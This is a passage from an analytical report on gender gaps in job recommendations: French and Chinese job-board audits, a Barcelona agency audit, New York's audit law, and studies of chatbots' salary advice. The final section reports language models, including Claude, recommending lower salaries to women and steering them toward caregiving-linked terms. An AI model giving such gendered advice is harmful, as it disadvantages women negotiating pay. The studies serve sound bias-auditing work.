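If applying costs the equivalent of 20 euros, a person who expects a 50 per cent chance of success applies when the job is worth at least 40 euros more to them than their current situation. At a 10 per cent chance, the job must be worth at least 200 euros more. If women underestimate their chances, they will apply for fewer well-paid jobs even if they want them as much as men do. The gap in applications then includes the effect of that underestimate.

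In the French results, the explained part of the gap may include unfair differences, and the unexplained part may include job-relevant differences in experience. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by adding the controls in steps, starting with qualifications, then occupation and hours, then the longest acceptable commute, and finally the lowest acceptable wage. Readers who reject a particular control could then see how much the result depends on it. Bied and colleagues report only the estimate with all the controls together.

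Some members of the team still considered the question open in 2025. TAU's *Fairness* (2025), an internship proposal from their research group at Paris-Saclay, states that the recommendations are no more biased than job seekers' applications. It then asks whether the researchers can do better, and lists "determining the desired biases at the population level" as an unsolved problem.

### Later field experiments

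In their 2026 paper on field experiments, Bied and colleagues tested several recommenders in the same region by emailing job seekers a link to ten vacancies recommended by a randomly assigned system. The experiments included 18,947 people in March 2022 and 30,973 in June 2023. In 2023, recommendations from two systems trained on past applications attracted about twice as many applications as recommendations that followed people's stated criteria. This suggests that stated criteria are an incomplete record of what people want, which is another reason to be cautious about treating Z as their preferences.

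The 2026 paper also argues that a recommender should not simply copy applications. An application shows that a job seemed worth applying for, but not how much the person stood to gain. Its model ranks vacancies by

value = p × [−ln(1 − a)]

where a is the probability that the person applies and p is the probability of being hired after applying. If a person has a 10 per cent probability of applying for each of two jobs, but a 6 per cent chance of getting one and a 2 per cent chance of getting the other, the values are about 0.0063 and 0.0021. The job that is easier to get is worth three times as much.

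This ranking could reproduce discrimination even if the system knew everyone's preferences perfectly. If an employer is three times as likely to hire a man as an equally qualified woman, the vacancy has a third of the value for her that it has for him, and it ranks lower on her list. She avoids a probable rejection, but if such employers tend to pay well, the wage gap in recommendations grows. So a job seeker's interest in finding work soon can conflict with the aim of equal recommendations.

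The experiments' main results combine women and men, so they don't show whether the two groups responded differently. The machine-learning recommender's inputs included the job seeker's sex, which the researchers had withheld from MUSE in the 2023 audit. The later systems' gaps may therefore differ from those found in the audit. The 2026 paper calls fairness a central concern and suggests adjusting the ranked lists to meet a fairness constraint.

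According to Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, the website of the research project behind MUSE, a large randomised trial of weekly recommendations is under way. The recommendations go to about 90 per cent of job seekers in some local job markets, 25 per cent in others and none in a third group. The team also plans randomised trials of its fairness adjustments. These trials could show whether women apply for the jobs that a debiased system recommends.

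## Four Chinese job boards: identical profiles, different gender

A paired-profile audit submits profiles that are identical except for gender and compares the results. The French conditional gap relied on a statistical model to make real women and men comparable, whereas an audit uses invented profiles that are comparable by design. Economists have long used fictitious applications to test employers for discrimination. The same approach works on algorithms, and outsiders can use it without a company's data or cooperation.

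Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, ran an early experiment of this kind on Google's advertising. Their program, AdFisher, simulated 1,000 web users, each with a fresh browser. It set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to female for a random half and to male for the rest. All the simulated users then visited 100 popular employment websites and collected the text ads on the *Times of India* website.

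The simulated men saw two ads for a coaching service 1,852 times, while the simulated women saw them 318 times. The service was for people seeking executive jobs that pay over $200,000. The more common ad reached 402 of the 500 men and 60 of the 500 women. A classifier trained on the ads shown to 900 users could tell the gender of the other 100 with 93 per cent accuracy, which would almost never happen by chance.

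This was the only one of five gender experiments with a statistically significant result. When Datta and colleagues repeated it in July 2014, two months later, the accuracy was 55 per cent, close to guessing. Appearances of the coaching ads had fallen from 2,170 to 48, although all 48 were shown to male profiles. The original result therefore depended heavily on one advertiser's campaign. The researchers also couldn't tell whether Google, the advertiser or the interaction between them had caused the difference. Because the ads offered coaching, the experiment didn't measure the pay of any vacancies.

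### 1,120 pairs of job seekers

Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, applied the method to job recommendations. They audited China's four largest job boards, unnamed in the paper, which together have over 100 million active job seekers a month. On each board they chose 35 job types, each a narrow combination of industry and occupation, such as data analyst in computer software. These covered female-dominated, balanced and male-dominated work at junior, middle and senior levels.

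For each of 35 job types, they created profiles in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Each city had two pairs of one woman and one man, a younger pair with three years of experience and an older pair with 13. This gave 560 profiles (35 × 4 × 4) on each board and 2,240 profiles, or 1,120 pairs, across all four boards. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, current job, current pay and search criteria, and differed only in name and declared gender.

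Both members of a pair went through the same steps at the same time:

1. In round 0, they published their profiles, and the researchers immediately recorded up to 100 recommended jobs. The main analysis uses the top 20.
2. In round 1, two weeks later, they logged in again. The researchers recorded how often recruiters had viewed each profile and which ten jobs the board recommended first. The profiles applied to all ten and refreshed the page, and the researchers recorded another ten.
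3. Rounds 2 and 3 repeated these steps at two-week intervals.
4. Two weeks after round 3, the researchers counted the recruiters' views one last time.

This design should have produced 80 recommendations per profile, or 179,200 in total. The researchers collected only 177,320 because the boards blocked some accounts and some links were blank. The recommendations came from 81,231 different job ads. The researchers began creating the profiles in July 2020 and finished collecting data in April 2021.

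### Pairing instead of statistical controls

In the French model, the researchers had to estimate μ(Z), the part that depends on a person's search and qualifications:

Y = μ(Z) + τG + ε

In an audit, Z is identical within a pair, so μ(Z) drops out of the difference and only the effect of gender, τ, and chance, ε, remain:

Y_woman − Y_man = τ + (ε_woman − ε_man)

The profiles in each pair differ only in gender and name, so no hidden difference in experience or preferences can distort the result. Every male profile has a female counterpart, even in job types where real applicants are nearly all men. The average difference over many pairs is therefore the causal effect of declaring a gender and having a name to match.

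Two identical profiles can still get different jobs by chance, because a board processes one list before the other or spreads applicants across vacancies. The resulting differences in pay largely cancel in an average over 1,120 pairs, since they favour the woman about as often as the man. But chance can only raise the share of jobs that only one member of a pair sees, because that share can't be negative. Zhang and Kuhn therefore do not treat a difference between two lists as proof of bias. They had no pairs of the same gender, which would have shown how much two identical men's lists differ by chance.

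### Shared recommendations and the size of the pay gap

On average, 87.6 per cent of the jobs recommended to one member of a pair were also recommended to the other. In a list of 80 jobs, that is about 70 shared jobs and 10 unique to one gender. The jobs recommended only to men paid 3,118 yuan (about $490) a year more than those recommended only to women, a difference of 1.54 per cent.

The shared jobs cannot contribute to the pay gap, because both people see them. Let d be the share of unique jobs, c the mean pay of the shared jobs, and m and f the mean pay of the jobs unique to the man and the woman. Then

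men's mean = (1 − d) × c + d × m

women's mean = (1 − d) × c + d × f

recommended-wage gap = d × (m − f)

With the audit's figures, the gap is 0.124 × 1.54 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent. In yuan, it is 0.124 × 3,118, or about 390 a year, on jobs that pay around 200,000.

The four boards show how much the overlap matters. The percentages below are the gap on each board divided by its average advertised pay.

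| Board | Recommendations unique to one gender | Pay gap among unique jobs | Pay gap among all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 1.5% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 1.4% | 0.17% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.19% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 1.6% | 0.25% |

Among unique jobs, the pay gap is nearly the same on all four boards. Across all recommendations, it is twice as large on the fourth board as on the first, almost entirely because women's and men's lists differ more on the fourth. The gap is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level only when the boards are combined. The combined gap's 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, is about 0.5 to 2.5 per cent among unique jobs, which implies about 0.07 to 0.3 per cent across all recommendations.

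The choice of denominator also explains why the paper's headline figures shrank. The 2024 abstract of *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* described only the jobs unique to one gender, and reported that women's jobs had 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female content. The 2025 abstract gives 0.07 standard deviations, which is 0.58 × 0.124. The underlying result is the same, but the later figure measures the difference across a woman's whole list instead of only among the jobs unique to one gender.

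An even earlier version, *Measuring Algorithmic Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (Zhang, 2021), reported that 9.72 per cent of recommendations were unique to one gender and that jobs recommended only to men paid 1.9 per cent more than those recommended only to women, though the difference was only marginally significant. Multiplying the two figures gives a gap of 0.18 per cent across all recommendations. So the most prominent pay figure fell from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent over four years, while the gap across all recommendations hardly changed.

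Including the shared jobs can also make a real gap look statistically insignificant. An appendix to the 2025 paper estimates the gap from all the recommendations in rounds 1 to 3 and gets about 500 yuan with a standard error of 655, which is far from significant. That regression treats each shared job as two separate observations, one for the woman and one for the man. Variation in the shared jobs' pay therefore adds to the standard error, even though their pay cancels exactly within each pair. Estimating the gap among the unique jobs and then multiplying by their share avoids the problem.

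The 0.2 per cent figure depends somewhat on the method. Another appendix compares men's and women's unique jobs with the shared ones. Men's pay about 4,600 yuan less and women's about 9,500 yuan less. That 4,900 yuan difference would make the gap across all recommendations 0.3 per cent.

Both figures are also unaffected by the order of the jobs in each list. Only 39 per cent of positions held the same job for the woman and the man, so many shared jobs appeared higher on one list than on the other. People are more likely to click on jobs near the top. If the better-paid shared jobs tended to be lower on women's lists, the gap among the first few jobs would be larger than 0.2 per cent. The paper doesn't report pay by position.

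### Differences in seniority and wording

The jobs recommended only to men also required more experience and more often came from firms with at least 1,000 employees. In the table, a positive figure means a higher value for men.

| | Jobs unique to one gender | All recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | +1.54% | +0.2% |
| Experience requested | +7.2% (0.17 years) | +0.9% |
| Firms with 1,000 or more employees (percentage points) | +2.6 | +0.3 |
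| Stereotypically female wording (standard deviations) | −0.576 | −0.07 |
| Stereotypically male wording (standard deviations) | +0.132 | +0.02 |

The education requirements did not differ significantly. Zhang and Kuhn calculated how much more the boards' ads offered for each extra year of experience and for a job at a large firm. At those rates, the differences in experience and firm size would produce a pay gap of 3,901 yuan, more than the 3,118 yuan they found. The pay gap therefore seems to exist because the boards showed men slightly more senior jobs at larger firms. The gap was widest in male-dominated job types.

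To measure wording, the researchers identified the 172 most common words and phrases in the ads. They then tested whether each appeared more often in the jobs unique to one gender. After correcting for the number of tests, 36 were more common in women's jobs and 22 in men's. These are some of the largest differences, in percentage points:

| More common in women's jobs | Difference | More common in men's jobs | Difference |
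|---|---|---|---|
| Figure (physique) | 18.4 | Leadership | 4.7 |
| Temperament | 9.9 | Working under pressure | 4.3 |
| Careful | 9.3 | Easy commute | 3.6 |
| Assist | 8.1 | Planning | 3.4 |
| Marriage leave | 7.3 | Allowance | 3.4 |

Zhang and Kuhn used four outside sources to score how stereotypically female each word was, because a word can be more common in women's jobs without being a stereotype. The sources were lists from earlier research, a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a survey in China and ChatGPT. A word got one point for each source that linked it to women; for example, "patient" scored 4 and "careful" scored 2. They added up the points in each ad to measure its stereotypically female wording, and measured male wording the same way.

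Jobs shown only to women differed from those shown only to men by 0.576 standard deviations in female wording, compared with 0.027 in pay, 0.053 in firm size and 0.081 in experience. Female wording accounted for 9.3 per cent of the variation in which gender saw a job, while pay, education, experience and firm size together accounted for 1.4 per cent. If the measures were normally distributed, using female wording to tell the two groups of jobs apart would give an AUC of about 0.66. Using pay would give about 0.51, barely better than chance.

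The main index may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because it uses only the 58 words that already differed between women's and men's jobs in the same data. With all 172 words, the difference in female wording falls to 0.41 standard deviations, still about 15 times the difference in pay. According to the paper's summary, men's jobs had more male wording on all four boards, but its table for the second board shows slightly less. The table is probably correct, since the four boards' results average to the combined result only if the second board's is negative.

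An audit that measured only pay would have found a gap of 0.2 per cent and missed most of what the boards did differently for women. Some of those differences may also affect earnings. Men's unique jobs more often mentioned commission, stock, allowances and rewards. The audit measured pay as the midpoint of the advertised range, so if employers leave these extras out of the range, the gap in total pay is larger than the gap in advertised pay. Women's jobs more often offered regular hours, flexible schedules and parental leave, which have value that the wage gap does not measure.

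### Content, recruiters and past applications

Zhang and Kuhn could use the rounds to test three ways a board might produce these gaps. The board might match content, comparing the profile with job ads or with other people's profiles. It might respond to recruiters by promoting jobs from those who viewed the profile. Or it might respond to the job seeker's own applications by recommending similar jobs, or jobs that other applicants for the same vacancies also chose.

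The gaps in experience and wording already existed in round 0, when the boards could use only content matching because the profiles had taken no action and recruiters had not yet seen them. Among unique jobs, those shown to men required 0.17 years more experience and had 0.55 standard deviations less female wording than those shown to women, almost the same as in the whole experiment. Chance could make the lists for otherwise identical profiles differ, but it could not consistently give women the jobs with more female wording, so the boards must have used the declared gender or possibly the name. The round 0 evidence for a pay gap is much weaker, since the gap of 2,389 yuan had a standard error of 2,502 and could easily be due to chance.

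Recruiters could find the profiles during the next two weeks, before the researchers used them to apply for any jobs. In that time, the share of unique jobs in the top ten rose from 9.7 to 12.2 per cent, the largest increase between any two consecutive measurements. Pairs that recruiters viewed more often also got lists that differed more afterwards, with about one more unique job per 100 recommendations for every ten extra views. This could partly reflect differences between job markets. The relation was about half as strong when the researchers compared pairs within the same job type and board, and they call the evidence suggestive. Recruiters viewed men's profiles 11.5 per cent more often than women's, but pairs with a larger gap in views did not differ more in the kinds of jobs recommended.

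The evidence on the job seeker's own actions is weaker still. The cleanest test compares the ten jobs shown just before the profiles applied with the ten shown seconds later, before recruiters could react. The share of unique jobs rose by 1.1 percentage points, but none of the gaps in job characteristics grew significantly. Over the whole experiment, the gap in female wording did grow, but among individual boards the increase was clearly significant only on the two with the best-paid jobs. Recruiters' reactions could also have contributed to the increase.

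Zhang and Kuhn conclude that content matching was the main cause and that the other two mechanisms contributed relatively little. Zhang's 2021 version gave more weight to past applications and recruiters' behaviour. The disagreement is again partly about whether to measure gaps among unique jobs or across all recommendations. Among unique jobs, the round 0 gaps account for nearly all of the later ones. But the unique share of the top ten had risen to 17.6 per cent by the last round, so the gap in female wording across all recommendations grew from just over 0.04 to more than 0.10 standard deviations. More than half of the final gap therefore appeared after round 0.

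Random drift between the lists is unlikely to explain this growth. If the additional unique jobs had differed only by chance, the gap in wording among the unique jobs would have shrunk, but it stayed about the same. Zhang and Kuhn also argue that content matching should not produce a growing gap, because the profiles never changed. By their reasoning, recruiters' reactions and past applications mattered more for the whole list than the paper's conclusion suggests.

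Real job seekers might see more or less growth than this. The fictitious ones applied to the jobs listed first, whereas a real woman who ignored stereotyped jobs might then see fewer of them. The experiment also did not follow the similar jobs that the boards suggest immediately after each application, which three of the boards let users apply to all at once.

### Kinds of bias outside the experiment

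Both profiles in a pair listed the same narrow job type as their current and desired work. The boards mostly recommended jobs of that type, so the audit could hardly detect steering between occupations. For example, a board could steer women with vague search criteria towards secretarial work and men towards sales without affecting the results. The audit measures something like the gap within each field in the earlier two-field example, where the whole raw gap came from women and men looking for work in different fields.

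The profiles also contained only the basic information that the boards require, in the boards' own format, so the women's and men's texts were the same. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards could reduce the gaps by removing gender as an input or by adversarial debiasing. For these profiles, hiding the gender and name from the system would remove any systematic gap in round 0, because nothing else distinguishes the women's profiles from the men's. Real résumés differ in wording, and earlier sections showed that an embedding can pick up gender from those differences, so hiding gender and name might not remove the gap for real job seekers.

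The pairs represent well-educated workers in four of China's richest cities, with average pay about twice that of urban workers nationally. The data are from 2020 and 2021, and the boards may have changed their systems since. Google's coaching ads nearly vanished within two months, so an audit's result can go out of date quickly.

All four boards require users to declare a gender, and according to Zhang and Kuhn, China permits recommendation algorithms to use it. The audit therefore shows what boards did with information they could lawfully use, not how large the gap would be on a board that can only infer gender.

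Using gender in recommendations can be lawful but still unfair, and Zhang and Kuhn see a dilemma in it. The profiles did not state any preference about flexible hours, night work or travel, so the boards were in effect using gender to guess. A good guess saves time for women who want what most women want. But it also violates the principle that identical résumés should be treated identically, and it makes suitable jobs harder to find for a woman who would happily travel or a man who needs regular hours. Zhang and Kuhn propose that boards ask people directly about these preferences, which would reduce the algorithm's need to infer them from gender.

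## Barcelona's employment agency: equal hiring rates, unequal salaries

On the Chinese job boards, software alone chose which jobs to show, but at Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, analysts use a commercial search platform to find registered job seekers who fit an employer's vacancy. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 of the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women and men were about equally likely to get a job, but the vacancies matched to women paid less.

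Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, which sells audits of algorithms. The European Union funded the work through a research project in which Eticas is a partner, according to the EU's project database, CORDIS. One of the audit's recommendations is continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, which would bring organisations like Eticas more business.

### How the agency fills a vacancy

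1. An employer sends the agency a vacancy with its requirements, hours and salary range, and the agency assigns it to one analyst.
2. The analyst translates the requirements into filters and keywords.
3. The platform, TalentClue, searches the database and returns a ranked list of profiles.
4. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
5. The employer interviews the shortlisted people and decides whom to hire.

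The system looks for people to fit a job, the reverse of a usual job recommender. But each record still links a person to a vacancy, so comparing the average salaries of the vacancies linked to women and to men gives a recommended-wage gap.

Neither the agency nor the auditors could find out how TalentClue ranks profiles. The agency also keeps no record of the search keywords, the profiles the search left out, or the analysts' reasons for rejecting people.

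### Hires and salaries

Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hiring rate for women was therefore about 93 per cent of the rate for men.

The evidence for equal hiring is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. In an ordinary significance test, a difference of 1.7 percentage points would be significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so the records must contain fewer hires than that, which is less than 1 per cent of the total. The agency also doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions, so the hires it knows about may not be typical.

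The salary figures are based on far more records. Vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of 16,492 euros a year, compared with 17,639 euros for men, a gap of 1,147 euros, or 6.5 per cent of the men's figure. Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, and the difference was significant in 12. The largest gaps were in internet and technology (2,012 euros), engineering and automotive (1,994 euros), art and design (1,727 euros) and real estate and architecture (1,675 euros).

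Women's concentration in low-paid sectors therefore can't explain the whole gap. But one sector can include both low-paid and high-paid jobs, such as receptionist and engineer at an engineering company. The Barcelona data include education levels but, unlike the French data, no qualifications, skills or work experience, so they can't show whether equally qualified women and men were matched with equally paid jobs.

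Some of the 12 significant results might also disappear in a stricter test, because the same person or vacancy can appear in many records.

### The disparate impact ratio

To compare shortlisting, Galdón-Clavell used the disparate impact ratio (DIR):

DIR = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. Galdón-Clavell uses that figure as a benchmark and notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent threshold.

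For vacancies paying 15,000 to 24,000 euros, analysts shortlisted 7.43 per cent of the women matched to them and 9.45 per cent of the men. The ratio in the table is the women's rate divided by the men's, which here is 0.786.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15,000 euros | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| 15,000 to 24,000 euros | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
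| Above 24,000 euros | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid vacancies and worse in both of the better-paid bands. The middle band is below the benchmark and the top band is above it, but this difference means little, because one more shortlisted woman per 1,000 would have lifted the middle band to 0.80.

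Galdón-Clavell doesn't report the salaries of the shortlisted vacancies, but shortlisting probably widened the pay gap that already existed among the matches. If women's and men's matches were spread evenly over three kinds of vacancy, paying 12,000, 19,000 and 28,000 euros, there would be no gap among the matches. With the shortlisting rates in the table, the vacancies women were shortlisted for would then pay about 510 euros less on average than the men's.

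Men were at a disadvantage in at least one sector, healthcare, where women's share rose from 70.7 per cent of matched candidates to 75.6 per cent of shortlisted ones. This implies a ratio of 0.78 for men, also below the benchmark. In real estate and architecture, women's share fell from 27.0 to 14.6 per cent, which implies a ratio of 0.46 for women.

The overall gap in shortlisting narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18 to 9 per cent. Halving both groups' rates would have halved the gap to about 3.3 points, so the fall in the overall rate explains only part of the change. If there were equal numbers of women and men, the ratio between the two groups' rates rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. The audit gives no salary gap for individual years, so it doesn't show whether the pay of women's matches also improved.

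The salary bands seem to leave out many records. Analysts shortlisted 11.89 per cent of men overall but no more than 9.45 per cent in any band, which would be impossible if the bands covered every record. The missing records are probably for vacancies with no stated salary. If analysts shortlisted 15 per cent of the men in those records, the records would make up at least 44 per cent of the men's total. Including them might make the salary gap larger or smaller.

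The figures for missing gender data are also inconsistent. Galdón-Clavell writes that 24 per cent of records lack gender, which would leave about 378,000, but also gives more than 240,000 records for each of the two groups, or more than 480,000 in total.

### Part-time work

Galdón-Clavell never mentions adjusting the salaries for hours worked, and a difference in hours alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose every job had the same hourly pay, which came to 18,000 euros a year full-time and 9,000 half-time. If the share of half-time jobs were 13 percentage points higher among women's matches than among men's, women's average salary would be about 1,170 euros lower.

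However, the salaries might already be full-time equivalents. Barcelona Activa's *Cultura & Innovation Manager*, a part-time vacancy from 2024, lists 21,000 to 24,000 euros in the platform's salary field, but its description gives 9,000 to 12,500 euros for about 20 hours a week. Doubling the pay in the description gives 18,000 to 25,000 euros, so the employer may have entered a full-time salary in the field. If most employers did this, part-time work would explain little of the gap. But this is one vacancy from after the audited period, and other employers may have filled in the field differently.

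The agency's data record whether each vacancy was full-time or part-time, so the auditors could have calculated the salary gap for full-time vacancies alone. That would remove most of the uncertainty and show whether the disadvantages in full-time and middle-salary jobs are separate findings. Galdón-Clavell counts them as two of five disparities that an aggregate comparison misses, but they may largely overlap if most of the vacancies below 15,000 euros were part-time.

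### Candidates' preferences

Galdón-Clavell argues that differences in preferences can't explain the full-time disparity, because analysts decide which vacancies to match people to. But according to the agency's own description of the service, Barcelona Activa's *Access to job offers*, analysts search the database and send the offer to suitable candidates, who can turn it down. Those who do drop out of the selection for that job, so preferences may still contribute to the disparity.

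Suppose analysts initially chose 11.87 per cent of both the women and the men matched to full-time vacancies, and all the men accepted. If 24 per cent of the chosen women declined, the women's shortlisting rate would be 9.0 per cent, as in the audit. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published data can't rule it out.

Candidates could also apply for some vacancies themselves. For example, Barcelona Activa's *Adjunt/a Direcció Gestió Projecte* (2022), from the audited period, advertised a deputy project manager job at 40,000 to 45,000 euros a year, with applications accepted only through a TalentClue link. The audit doesn't give the number of records that began with an application, but the title of its chart of salary bands refers to the "role applied to".

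The argument also conflicts with the audit's own section on limitations, where Galdón-Clavell writes that differences in shortlisting and salaries may reflect the characteristics of applicants, the platform and the analysts' discretion, and that the data can't separate these causes. This more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better.

### Software, analysts and qualifications

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record which filters they use. The agency's website says it doesn't handle vacancies with gender criteria and allows age criteria only for jobs tied to certain hiring subsidies. The data wouldn't show an unlawful or careless use of the sex filter, or a ranking method that placed women lower.

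Analysts could also produce a gap even if the search engine were neutral. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites several studies in which recruiters judged otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the candidate's demographic group. In Barcelona, analysts influence the results by choosing keywords and reviewing profiles. The salary gap among matches arises before the final review, so the review can't have caused it, but the choice of keywords could have.

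Differences between the candidates may be another cause. Analysts shortlisted people with higher education at rates 40 to 42 per cent lower than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. Women made up 58 to 62 per cent of several of the higher-education groups, so they would have had a lower shortlisting rate even if analysts had treated women and men with the same education equally. Galdón-Clavell recognises this effect but does not compare women and men within each education level.

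The agency could separate some of these causes by saving each search, its ranked results and the final shortlist. A paired-profile audit like the one in China would show whether TalentClue itself treats women and men differently.

### What New York's audit law measures

Galdón-Clavell contrasts the Barcelona audit with Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it and sets out the requirements in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers and employment agencies may use a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion only if they meet these conditions:

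- An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer or agency has published a summary of the results.
- Candidates who live in the city have had at least ten business days' notice that the employer or agency will use the tool.

The auditor must calculate selection rates, or rates based on the tool's scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) explains that the auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The resulting "impact ratio" is calculated in the same way as the disparate impact ratio. The law doesn't require anyone to act on a low ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

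The required calculations don't include pay. If a tool selects 100 of 1,000 women for jobs at 18,000 euros and 100 of 1,000 men for jobs at 24,000 euros, both selection rates are 10 per cent and the impact ratio is 1, despite a wage gap of 6,000 euros. Calculating the ratio separately for each salary band might not reveal the gap either. A tool could consider most women for low-paid jobs and most men for well-paid ones, then select 10 per cent of each group in every band. Every ratio would be 1, because selection rates don't show which jobs people were considered for.

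Galdón-Clavell goes further and argues that such an audit would find the Barcelona system non-discriminatory, because it would compare only registered and hired candidates. But DCWP counts screening as an employment decision, so an auditor could compare shortlisting rates instead. The ratio of about 0.69 for 2017 would then have been a clear warning, but the 0.87 for 2022 would not.

Such a law might not cover much of the agency's work, because the New York rules don't apply to searches of a résumé bank for people who haven't applied for a specific job, which is how Barcelona Activa fills most of its vacancies. Auditors may also leave out any category with less than 2 per cent of the data. In Barcelona, they could leave out the 285 records of non-binary candidates, only 3.51 per cent of whom made a shortlist.

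DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how it handled complaints. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

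## Language models that recommend jobs and salaries

Job seekers can also ask a chatbot for advice. In a survey of 2,131 adults reported by the trade publication HR Dive, one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate. A chatbot built on a large language model doesn't need a list of vacancies, and it can suggest a salary as well as a job.

Researchers test these models much as Zhang and Kuhn tested the Chinese job boards. They write a prompt, change only a name, a pronoun or a stated gender, submit each version many times and compare the answers. If the model suggests jobs, the recommended-wage gap is the difference in average pay between the jobs it suggests for women and for men. Most studies instead fix the job and ask what salary a person should request or receive. This measures the salary gap for the same job but leaves out any steering of women and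 men towards different jobs.

Researchers need to repeat each prompt because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different salaries. If the answers have a standard deviation of $6,200 and each version of the prompt gets 30 answers, the standard error of the gap in average salary is about $1,600, so a test could easily miss a real gap of $2,400. With 3,000 answers per version, the standard error is about $160. But repeating a prompt doesn't show whether another name or wording would produce the same gap.

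### Early tests

In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend who had just lost one. They called the friend "he" or "she", and most prompts named a country the friend might have to return to. The models also gave each job's average pay. Both models suggested assistant and administrative jobs more often for women, and trades such as electrician and mechanic more often for men. With two of the three prompt wordings, ChatGPT was over 20 percentage points more likely to suggest driving, warehouse or labouring work for men than for women.

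These differences did not produce a consistent pay gap. Across 19 countries and a prompt that named no country, ChatGPT's median salary, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, was higher for men in eight cases, higher for women in seven and the same in five. Country affected salaries much more than gender did. The medians were about $30,000 for friends who might return to Mexico and at least $85,000 for every other country. When the prompt named no country, the medians were $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women.

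In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to act as a hiring manager and recommend a salary for a given occupation. They used 320 first names and 28 occupations, and in one version added a biography without gendered words. The median salaries recommended for women and men were almost identical, and the means differed slightly. With biographies, the gap averaged 0.4 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 1.0 per cent for Llama 3 across 16 occupations, ignoring which gender was ahead. In official US earnings data for the same occupations, the average gap was 13 per cent.

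Most of the statistically significant gaps favoured men. But when the same models had to choose one person from a list of eight names, they favoured women in more than 70 per cent of the occupations that the researchers could compare with US data.

### Advice for salary negotiations

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested newer models on advice for people about to negotiate a job offer. Its two experiments, from October 2026, used 86,000 queries.

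The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests in which the candidate stated their gender. The candidates were 35 or 45 years old and applying to be a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The recommended salary was on average $2,408 higher for men (95 per cent interval $2,097 to $2,720), and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job.

In the second experiment, only first names and pronouns indicated gender. Born and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. All four recommended higher salaries for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915.

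The four-model average of $5,820 depends heavily on Claude. Each model received the same number of queries, so the published figures imply an average gap of about $2,900 for the other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,500, close to the result of the first experiment. Born and colleagues therefore emphasise the consistent direction of the gap rather than its average size.

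The models also recommended a wider salary range for men. Claude's ranges spanned an average of $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

The models suggested different priorities to women and men, as well as different pay. In the first experiment, advice to women contained 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 per cent of those of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89 per cent of the mentions of client engagement and 61 per cent of those of stock options or equity.

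In the second experiment, the models ranked the same 25 employment terms for every candidate. The table gives some of the largest differences as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women.

| Higher priority for women | Odds ratio | Higher priority for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Stock options or equity | 0.61 |
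| Parental leave | 2.26 | Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance package | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Salary increases | 0.75 |

For example, an odds ratio of 2.32 means that if a model placed remote work among the top five terms for 30 per cent of men, it would do so for about 50 per cent of women. The models ranked ten terms significantly higher for women and 14 higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

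Born and colleagues also asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a family's breadwinner or its caregiver. The more people linked a term to caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in absolute value. No prompt mentioned children or a wish for flexible hours.

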